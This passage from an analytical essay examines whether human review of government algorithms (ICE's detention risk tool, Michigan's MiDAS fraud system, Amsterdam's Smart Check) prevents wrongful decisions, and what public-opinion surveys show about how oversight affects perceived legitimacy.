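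*Velesaca v. Decker*, a 2020 court opinion, describes how ICE then changed the tool, according to the people suing the agency. At first the tool could recommend release, release on bond, or detention without bond, or it could leave the decision to a supervisor. (Someone released on bond puts up money and loses it if they don't appear.) ICE removed the bond option in 2015 and the release option in mid-2017, after which the tool could only recommend detention or pass the case to a supervisor.

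According to The Daily Beast's *Is ICE's 'Risk Tool' Sentencing Innocents to COVID-19 Death?*, ICE confirmed in 2018 that the tool no longer recommended release, but said its officials could always override a recommendation to detain. On paper, then, an officer with the power to order release reviewed each detained person's case.

At ICE's New York office, officers' power to make the final decision made little difference. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit say that between 2013 and June 2017 the office released 47% of the people the government considered low-risk, and 4% afterwards. *ICE's New York City office forced to stop secretive no-release policy*, an article on the partisan website Daily Kos, reports these figures from the lawsuit. If they are right, the release rate fell this far even though officers kept the final say throughout.

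The figures don't show that the software caused the change. The ACLU's New York affiliate and the Bronx Defenders allege in their complaint that the office adopted a "No-Release Policy" around the time ICE altered the tool, and then treated recommendations to detain as binding in practice. Perhaps officers deferred to the software or found it too much trouble to override a default. Or perhaps their managers wanted everyone detained, and officers would have detained them whatever the software recommended.

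*Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, which analyses data that ICE had to release, gives officers a more active role, accusing them of manipulating the tool to detain low-risk people routinely. On that account, officers were carrying out a policy rather than failing to correct the software, and the software's output laundered that policy by making it look like individual assessment.

This case also has two conflicting rules. According to The Intercept (2020), the plaintiffs argued that federal immigration law requires officers to decide about each person individually, and that ICE's practice violated both that law and the constitutional right to due process. Under the rule they describe, detaining every low-risk person involves many application errors, even though each recommendation was correct under the altered tool's rule.

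The child-protection staff in Allegheny County were also allowed to disagree with their software, but they did so often. Perhaps their managers expected them to.

The lawsuit began in February 2020. Soon afterwards, a federal court ordered the New York office to assess fairly whether to release each person it arrested, and the parties settled in 2022. The plaintiffs' lawyers said in a filing, reported by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), that the office had gone back to detaining almost everyone. They said it released one person and offered bond to no one between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%.

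That rate appears to cover everyone the office dealt with, so we can't compare it directly with the 4% of low-risk people released before. It is also one side's account, and perhaps more of the people arrested in 2024 were dangerous. But if the lawyers are right that the old practice had returned, a legal duty to consider each person separately did not stop it for long, since an officer can do that and still decide against nearly everyone.

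### MiDAS

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. MiDAS made some fraud findings automatically and passed other cases to staff, which allows a rough comparison between the automated cases and those staff handled.

According to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, the system searched its records for suspicious claims and sent each claimant a questionnaire through an online mailbox that many had no reason to check. They had 10 days to answer before the system sent a letter accusing them of fraud. If they didn't appeal within 30 days, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Penalties could be 400%, so someone told to repay $1,000 might owe another $4,000.

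Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that a first review found 20,965 of 22,427 of these accusations (93%) to be wrong. This figure covers only some of the cases, though it is often quoted as the system's error rate. The agency then reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results.

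| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Findings that involved an investigator were about half as likely to be wrong. But the agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random, so it's hard to say how much the investigators helped.

If investigators received the same mix of cases as the software decided alone, 85 of every 100 accusations they reviewed would have been false and 15 true. The table includes only people who were penalized, so it leaves out everyone an investigator cleared. If investigators let all 15 true accusations stand and 44% of the final penalties were false, they must also have let about 12 false accusations stand. They would then have done very well, clearing about 73 of the 85 people falsely accused.

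Suppose instead that the software referred only the stronger cases, and that 44 out of every 100 accusations were false before an investigator saw them. The investigators could then have approved every accusation and produced the same error rate. The data fit both explanations and many in between. Under any of them, 44% is a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud, and staff failed to catch almost 10,000 false findings.

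In a May 2017 progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) said it had reviewed 14,454 of the fraud determinations that involved staff and reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had rested on averaging a person's wages over a three-month quarter.

The method was much like Robodebt's. Suppose Theo earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, loses his job, and claims benefits for the remaining eight. His employer reports wages of $6,500 for the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so he seems to have been working while claiming to be unemployed. An investigator who accepted the method would have had a reason to find Theo guilty. The US Department of Labor later stopped the agency from averaging wages this way.

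If the other reversals are any guide, investigators could have done much better just by gathering more facts. No one had to challenge a rule in the 15% of reversals where the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new, or in another 7.5% where information had arrived after the original decision.

A reversal also doesn't always mean the person had done nothing wrong. The agency reversed findings based on average wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. The agency says that, across all the cases it reviewed, most people whose fraud findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat. The accusation and penalty wronged them, but the agency could still fairly ask for the overpayment back. A human reviewer is much better placed than software to find out whether a mistake was honest, because the reviewer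 can phone the claimant and ask.

According to *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017), trained staff have investigated and decided every fraud case since August 2015, contacting the claimant or employer if they need more information. A state law later made human verification compulsory. The agency's figures don't show how many of the new findings were wrong. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions they heard on appeal, but that figure covers all types of cases, not just fraud, and excludes decisions that nobody appealed.

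Refunds and compensation took longer than correcting the procedure. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Victims waited nearly nine years for a separate $20 million settlement (University of Michigan, 2024).

### Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid mistakes like these by reviewing its software before relying on it. When somebody in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to refer the application to an investigator. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm that would do this first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more incorrect applications among those it investigated.

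An investigation can be unpleasant even for someone who eventually gets the benefit. Investigators can demand bank records, call people in for meetings and visit their homes unannounced. They find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate, according to figures a city official gave to the journalists whose work the Pulitzer Center republished. So Smart Check most directly affected whether applicants were investigated, rather than whether they were paid.

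The algorithm used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and how many addresses they had on file, but not their gender, nationality or age. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, three people handled the applications it flagged. One employee checked whether an application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third, in a different department, made the final decision. The city also trained staff to resist automation bias.

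Of these three checks, only the first could spare an innocent applicant the investigation. By the time the third employee approved the benefit, a colleague might already have read the applicant's bank statements and looked round their home.

The city also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte on the design, and all of them approved the project. It then compared the algorithm's choices with the findings of human investigators. In the first version, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly chosen for investigation. The city adjusted the training data, and this difference nearly disappeared.

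Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an algorithm whose first version looked unfair to non-Dutch applicants by one measure and to Dutch applicants by another. It wrongly flagged about 18% of all non-Dutch applicants and 14% of all Dutch ones, but among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to share the burden of needless investigations evenly between groups. That reason is sensible, but it is a moral judgment that testing the software couldn't have supplied.

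The city tried the adjusted algorithm on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that the algorithm led to more investigations, not fewer, and was hardly more likely than caseworkers to find applications that deserved investigation. Bias also returned in a new form. The algorithm was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

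The city's own account is more favourable. Openresearch Amsterdam says that the algorithm seemed to do better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, and that the tests for bias were inconclusive. The disagreement is odd, because the journalists based their results on figures that the city calculated for them. In both accounts, the city could not be sure that the algorithm didn't discriminate.

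That was the official reason for stopping. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later told the council that he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve it. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The Participation Council, which had up to 15 members and represented people on benefits, had objected much earlier. It heard about the plan in late 2021, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. It said that using an algorithm on all applications was disproportionate because only about 3% were fraudulent.

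The Participation Council had several objections, some easier for the city to answer than others. It objected to age as a risk factor, so the city removed age. It also complained that the city was using algorithms on people's data without democratic control. A public debate and a vote might have met that complaint, but the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

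The objection about proportion was harder to answer. If it is wrong to score everyone who asks for help because 3 in 100 might be cheating, it is still wrong even if the scores are unbiased and three officials check them. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, and other advocates thought the city should instead have been dealing with problems such as benefits that didn't keep up with the cost of living and officials who distrusted claimants.

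The best reply to this objection would have been that the algorithm reduced investigations, but in the pilot it did not. The city has to check applications somehow, and until 2007 it visited every applicant at home. Some applicants might gladly accept a risk score if it meant that fewer of them were investigated. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council was too afraid of another scandal ever to support the idea.

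The review of Smart Check stopped a system that might have treated people unfairly for years, which is evidence against the view that design review is always for show. But the city stopped because of bias, not because it agreed with the Participation Council. Recalling when the adjusted version had passed its tests, de Koning said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." If it had gone on passing, the city would probably have kept it without ever settling whether it should be scoring applicants at all.

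After removing the algorithm, the city went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to them was also a decision. Nobody had corrected the caseworkers' bias, and the city has repeatedly postponed a report on it.

### Which systems reach an inquiry

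Most of these systems became well known because they went badly wrong. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* acknowledges that earlier reporting, including Lighthouse's own, concentrated on the worst uses of such software. Governments also set up Royal Commissions to investigate systems that failed, rather than those that work well. So we shouldn't use scandals to estimate how often human review fails.

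Suppose governments run 200 systems, and officials properly review the outputs of 100 of them. Of those 100, 10 do serious harm, compared with 40 of the 100 without review. Inquiries investigate all 50 harmful systems and no others. Readers of their reports will find 10 systems with human review, and in all 10 the review will have failed. They won't see the other 90 reviewed systems, so they won't learn that serious harm was four times as common without review.

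Inquiries tend to examine systems whose failures drew attention, which can also make human review look better than it is. Robodebt sent obviously absurd debts to people who knew what they had earned, and many of them complained. A rule that takes a moderate sum from each person, with accurate arithmetic and a signature on every file, gives journalists much less to write about. If Ruth's agency always applies its rule correctly, it may never face an inquiry, and its officials' review will seem to have prevented problems.

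Politics and money also affect which cases we hear about. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* describes the Commission as an election promise by the party that replaced the government responsible for the scheme. The detention figures come from lawyers who were suing ICE. Neither fact makes the findings false, and the Commission heard 115 witnesses. But another scheme just as bad might have escaped attention because no rival politician or well-funded lawyer took an interest in it.

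Inquiries also examine events after the outcome is known. The warnings in early 2015 about Robodebt's legality look decisive now. To judge how useful such warnings usually are, we would need to know how many similar ones officials raised about schemes that turned out to be lawful, and how many bad schemes warnings stopped before they became public.

None of this matters if we only want to know whether something can happen. One case is enough to show that independent judges can approve a ruinous rule for years, or that a government can ignore a correct warning about its own plan. Inquiries can also trace how such failures happened, using documents and sworn evidence that no experiment would produce, but they can't show whether the Dutch court was typical.

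Two of the five cases suffer less from this problem. Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for its records in January 2023, before the pilot had begun, when the city expected Smart Check to succeed, and the journalists would have had a story whether it succeeded or failed. In Michigan, the agency eventually re-examined every unappealed fraud penalty from the period, so its figures don't depend on who complained. To learn how often human review works, somebody would have to pick government algorithms at random, including ones that nobody has complained about, and check both their arithmetic and their rules.

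## Surveys of how people judge reviewed and unreviewed decisions

Researchers have also asked the public what they think of decisions made by software, and whether human review changes their opinion. The answers can show whether review makes a decision look better, but it is much harder to tell from them whether review makes the decision less wrong.

### Companies that offer an appeal

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, ran nine online surveys, each with 384 to 538 American respondents. Respondents read 20 to 30 short descriptions of a company using a computer program to decide something, such as whom to hire at a grocery store or which insurance claims to pay. The details varied at random. Depending on the survey, a description might say that the result was good or bad for the person, that the program had partly relied on the person's race, or that the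 company had a particular safeguard. Respondents then used a slider to rate their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate" from −100 to +100, without seeing the numbers.

One of the safeguards was an appeal to a review board. The table gives average ratings with and without it.

| What the description said | No safeguard mentioned | Appeal available |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 33.2 | 35.8 |
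| Bad outcome | −4.1 | 17.9 |
| Good outcome, partly based on race | −34.2 | −24.6 |
| Bad outcome, partly based on race | −43.6 | −33.2 |

When race played no part, the appeal raised the average rating of bad outcomes by 22 points, from slightly below neutral to clearly above it. Respondents still rated bad outcomes well below good ones. The appeal made little difference to ratings of good outcomes, perhaps because someone who got the job has no reason to appeal.

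Some of those 22 points may have little to do with appeals, because the two averages come from different surveys and everyone in the second one read about some safeguard. In that survey, an appeal was worth only about 8 points more than a bare notice that a program had made the decision, averaged over good and bad outcomes.

Respondents rated decisions with human oversight lower than decisions that could be appealed. When the company had "hired a professional to oversee the automated decision", they rated the decision no higher than when the company only gave notice. In a survey that didn't mention outcomes, respondents rated it about 6 points lower. Perhaps they doubted that someone paid by the company would overrule the decision, whereas an appeal lets the applicant contest it.

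The ratings for bad outcomes are hard to interpret because a bad outcome isn't necessarily a wrong decision. A shop with one vacancy has to turn applicants away, and an insurer may rightly refuse to pay for something the policy doesn't cover. Respondents couldn't tell whether a particular refusal was justified, but they could infer that a mistaken one was more likely to be corrected if the applicant could appeal. Thinking better of the decision for that reason is reasonable and consistent with the independence claim.

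When the descriptions mentioned race, respondents knew what was wrong. An appeal raised their ratings by about 10 points, but the ratings stayed far below zero, even for people who had got what they wanted.

### Government programs that make mistakes

Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, came closer to holding the harm fixed. They asked 294 people to rate government decisions made by a computer program. The decisions were about mending potholes, funding schools, sending out police patrols, releasing prisoners on parole, and providing care such as wheelchairs or help at home under public health insurance. Each description said what share of the decisions had turned out wrong, from 10% to 50%. It also said whether the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the decision, had only told citizens about the program, or had done neither.

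Decisions with an overseer averaged 8.9 on the same scale from −100 to +100, those with only a notice averaged −3.9, and those with neither averaged −26.4. After Waldman and Martin controlled for the other details, decisions with an overseer scored 11 points higher than those with only a notice. The difference was 19 points for parole but only 2 points for potholes, and the 2-point difference could easily have been chance.

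Each extra 10 percentage points of error also lowered respondents' ratings by about 11 points, so hiring an overseer instead of giving notice made up for roughly 10 percentage points of error. On these figures, people would find a program that wrongly refuses care to 20 in every 100 patients but has an overseer about as legitimate as one that wrongly refuses 10 in every 100 and only gives notice.

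The overseer makes up for more error, about 30 percentage points, when it is compared with no safeguard instead of with a notice. That comparison is less fair, because the descriptions of programs with no safeguard said that the organisation "does not notify citizens or provide oversight", which sounds like an accusation and probably lowered the ratings by itself.

Even that comparison doesn't quite hold the harm fixed. The sentence about the professional overseer came after the error rate, so some respondents may have assumed that the organisation hired the overseer to deal with those errors, and expected fewer in future. They had to guess, because the description didn't say what the overseer could check or change. Ruth's agency could truthfully use the same sentence about the official who confirmed her pension.

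It isn't clear why an overseer helped government bodies and not companies, because the surveys differ in too many ways. One possible reason is that the descriptions of government programs always mentioned mistakes, which gave an overseer an obvious job. Another is that respondents expected a public body's overseer to be more independent.

### The same decision from a person and a machine

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports several studies that held the outcome fixed, most of them with about 240 people from the United States and Canada. In one study, participants read about Jason, a child who has been hit by a car and will probably be paralysed for life. A new operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Half of the participants read that a doctor decided to operate, and the other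 half read that a computer system called HealthComp did. In both versions the operation fails and Jason dies.

Participants then said whether the doctor or the computer should make such decisions, whether it was appropriate for them to do so, and whether it should be forbidden. On a combined scale from 1 to 5, where higher meant more permissible, the doctor scored 2.8 and HealthComp 1.9. The gap was about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call large. In a similar study of a missile strike that missed a terrorist and killed four children, a colonel scored 3.0 and a computer 1.7. People also preferred human deciders in the studies where the decision turned out well.

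Bigman and Gray asked participants about who should make such decisions, but not whether operating on Jason was wrong. The results therefore don't show that most people reject the independence claim, even though participants judged the same operation differently depending on who had ordered it. Someone could think that the surgery was the right choice and that a hospital should never let a computer make it. Permissibility, as Bigman and Gray use the term, is therefore close to one part of legitimacy, the decider's standing to decide.

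The descriptions of Jason's case were also rather loaded, calling the doctor compassionate and HealthComp "totally lacking in emotional compassion". This wording can't fully explain the gap, because the gap was wider in a study of parole that used no such language, with 3.4 for a committee and 1.8 for a computer. Participants in that study rated the computer's capacity for feelings at 1.2 out of 5, and the less they thought a decider could think or feel, the less they wanted it to decide. This fits Susienka's view that a decider should appreciate what a decision means for somebody's life, but it doesn't prove that people objected for that reason. Those who already disliked the idea of a computer deciding may have rated its mind lower as a result.

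In another study, Bigman and Gray limited the machine to giving advice and left the final decision to a human, as case review does. This reduced the aversion. Describing the machine as more expert also reduced it, but only when the description strongly emphasized that expertise. Making the machine seem more capable of feeling didn't help. The study of advice measured which decision-maker people would choose, so we can't infer from it that people would forgive a bad decision because a human had approved the machine's advice.

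People can also distrust a machine's advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies by Myers and Everett, published in 2025, with about 2,600 participants. People were warier of artificial moral advisers that gave utilitarian advice, meaning advice to do whatever does the most good overall, even if it harms an individual. So if a hospital's software recommended giving up on one patient to save two others, its users might still distrust the recommendation even if a doctor made the final decision.

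The preference for humans isn't fixed either. Waldman and Martin had another 305 people rate the same government decisions made by humans without any program, and the ratings averaged −8.7, lower than for programs with an overseer. An extra 10 percentage points of error also lowered the ratings of human deciders more than those of programs, by about 15 points instead of 11. People who read about a parole committee of legal and mental health experts may assume it is fairly good. They probably think less of it once they learn that it keeps the wrong prisoner in jail 30% of the time.

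Most of these respondents answered before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and using such software may since have changed what people expect of it. *Legit or Not?* (Sanchez Velez, 2025), a student thesis at Leiden University, reports a more recent experiment with 164 Dutch citizens. They saw algorithmic decisions by local government as less legitimate when no human oversaw them, and also when the task was complex. This agrees with the American findings about government. But each of the experiment's four versions had only about 41 participants, so its estimate of the effect of oversight is rough.

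### What people think of trials

Psychologists debated procedures and outcomes long before anyone surveyed people about algorithms. The American psychologist Tom Tyler found that people were willing to comply with decisions that went against them if they thought the process was fair. Zalnieriute's criticism of procedural safeguards relied on such research.

Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, argued that this changes when people have a moral conviction about how a case must end. They gave 136 students a newspaper account of a murder trial. In some versions, readers learned that the defendant or another man had boasted of the murders, which the police didn't know. Other versions left the defendant's guilt unclear. The detective either told the truth or lied when he asked a magistrate for a search warrant, and the jury either convicted or acquitted the defendant.

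Students then rated the fairness of the outcome on a scale from −4 to +4. Whether the verdict matched the defendant's guilt explained 41% of the variation in their ratings, and the procedure explained 3%. The detective's honesty made a noticeable difference only when guilt was unclear. The average rating was then 1.0 with the honest detective and −0.4 with the dishonest one, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

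A second experiment, with 123 students, tested a much worse violation of fair procedure. The defendant died in every version, but either the state executed him after a proper trial or a victim's father shot him on the way into court. When students knew whether he was guilty, the way he died did not significantly affect how fair they thought his death was. When they didn't know, they thought the execution fairer than the shooting.

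Skitka and Houston conclude that people saw the guilty man's death as equally fair either way, and the innocent man's as equally unfair. That conclusion is too strong for an experiment with about 20 students per version, which could easily miss a real difference. It is also unclear how much the results have to do with moral conviction. The students knew more than the jury did, and nobody needs an unusually strong conviction to think it unfair to execute a man they know is innocent.

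A study by Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen, which Skitka and Houston describe, measured convictions directly. It followed a random sample of Americans through the case of Elián González, a five-year-old Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami were fighting to keep him from his father. Weeks before federal agents removed him by force, the researchers asked people whether the authorities were handling the case fairly and how strongly they felt about where he should live. The strength of people's convictions best predicted how fair they later judged the procedure and the result to be. Their earlier opinion of the procedure added no significant predictive power.

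In 2008 Napier and Tyler disputed the claim that moral conviction overrides concern for fair procedure, and Skitka and Mullen defended it in a reply. The results depend a lot on which question researchers ask. The 41% figure comes from asking students whether the outcome was fair. When Skitka and Houston asked the same students whether the investigation and trial were fair, the detective's conduct explained 17% of the variation in their answers, and the match between guilt and verdict explained 14%. So due process mattered somewhat even in Skitka and Houston's own experiment.

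Tyler's work on legitimacy, by contrast, measures whether people feel obliged to obey. A father who loses a custody case may be sure that the judge got it wrong and still hand over his daughter because the judge listened to him. His answers would support Skitka on whether the outcome was fair, and Tyler on whether people accept decisions they dislike.

Ordinary opinion seems to favour part of the independence claim, at least when people know the right answer. Few of the students thought that a proper trial made it fair to execute an innocent man. They gave the procedure more weight when they didn't know the right answer. This makes sense because a proper trial is some evidence that the verdict is correct.

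### What approval can show

In an imaginary survey, 1,000 people read about the cut to Ruth's benefit. Half learn that nobody looked at her file, and 150 of these 500 call the cut acceptable. The other half learn that a trained official reviewed the file and confirmed the decision, and 250 call it acceptable. We don't yet know why 100 more people approved of the cut in the second group, so we can't conclude that the review made it more acceptable.

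Some of them may believe that we owe people a human decision, and that the agency has now given Ruth one. That moral claim needs an argument, however many people make it. Others may wrongly assume that the official thought about Ruth's care and found the cut reasonable. We could find out how many people made that mistake by running the survey again and telling respondents that the official could check only her pension. If approval fell back to 150, the original increase would have depended on the misunderstanding.

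Quick reactions to an unexplained overseer are better evidence of how an agency will look than of whether it has wronged anyone. In the government survey, people rated 30 descriptions in about 10 minutes, or 20 seconds each. Philosophers might reply that they also treat people's judgments about cases as evidence. The case against the independence claim, for example, relied on most readers agreeing that the council should have held its referendum on the bypass. But that example specified what stayed the same, and readers could take their time to consider why the vote mattered.

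The same applies to results that favour human deciders. If a majority disapproves when a machine decides to operate on Jason, that doesn't show that the hospital wronged him by letting it decide. Martin and Waldman say that they measured perceptions, and they don't claim that any safeguard makes the use of algorithms legitimate in a democratic society.

Perceptions still matter for laundering, which works only if people believe that the review process makes a decision more justified. If public approval rises after an agency hires an overseer but just as many patients go without care, the overseer has made the harm look more justified without reducing it. The government survey is some evidence that this happens, but it would be stronger evidence if respondents had known that the overseer wouldn't prevent any mistakes. The results about race suggest that laundering has a limit, because respondents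 gave companies little credit for offering an appeal once they knew that race had influenced the decision.

These respondents were also judging what had happened to somebody else. Ruth knows what she pays her carer and which mornings she spends in bed, so she is more like the students who knew that the defendant was innocent. The official's signature is more likely to reassure her neighbours than Ruth herself.
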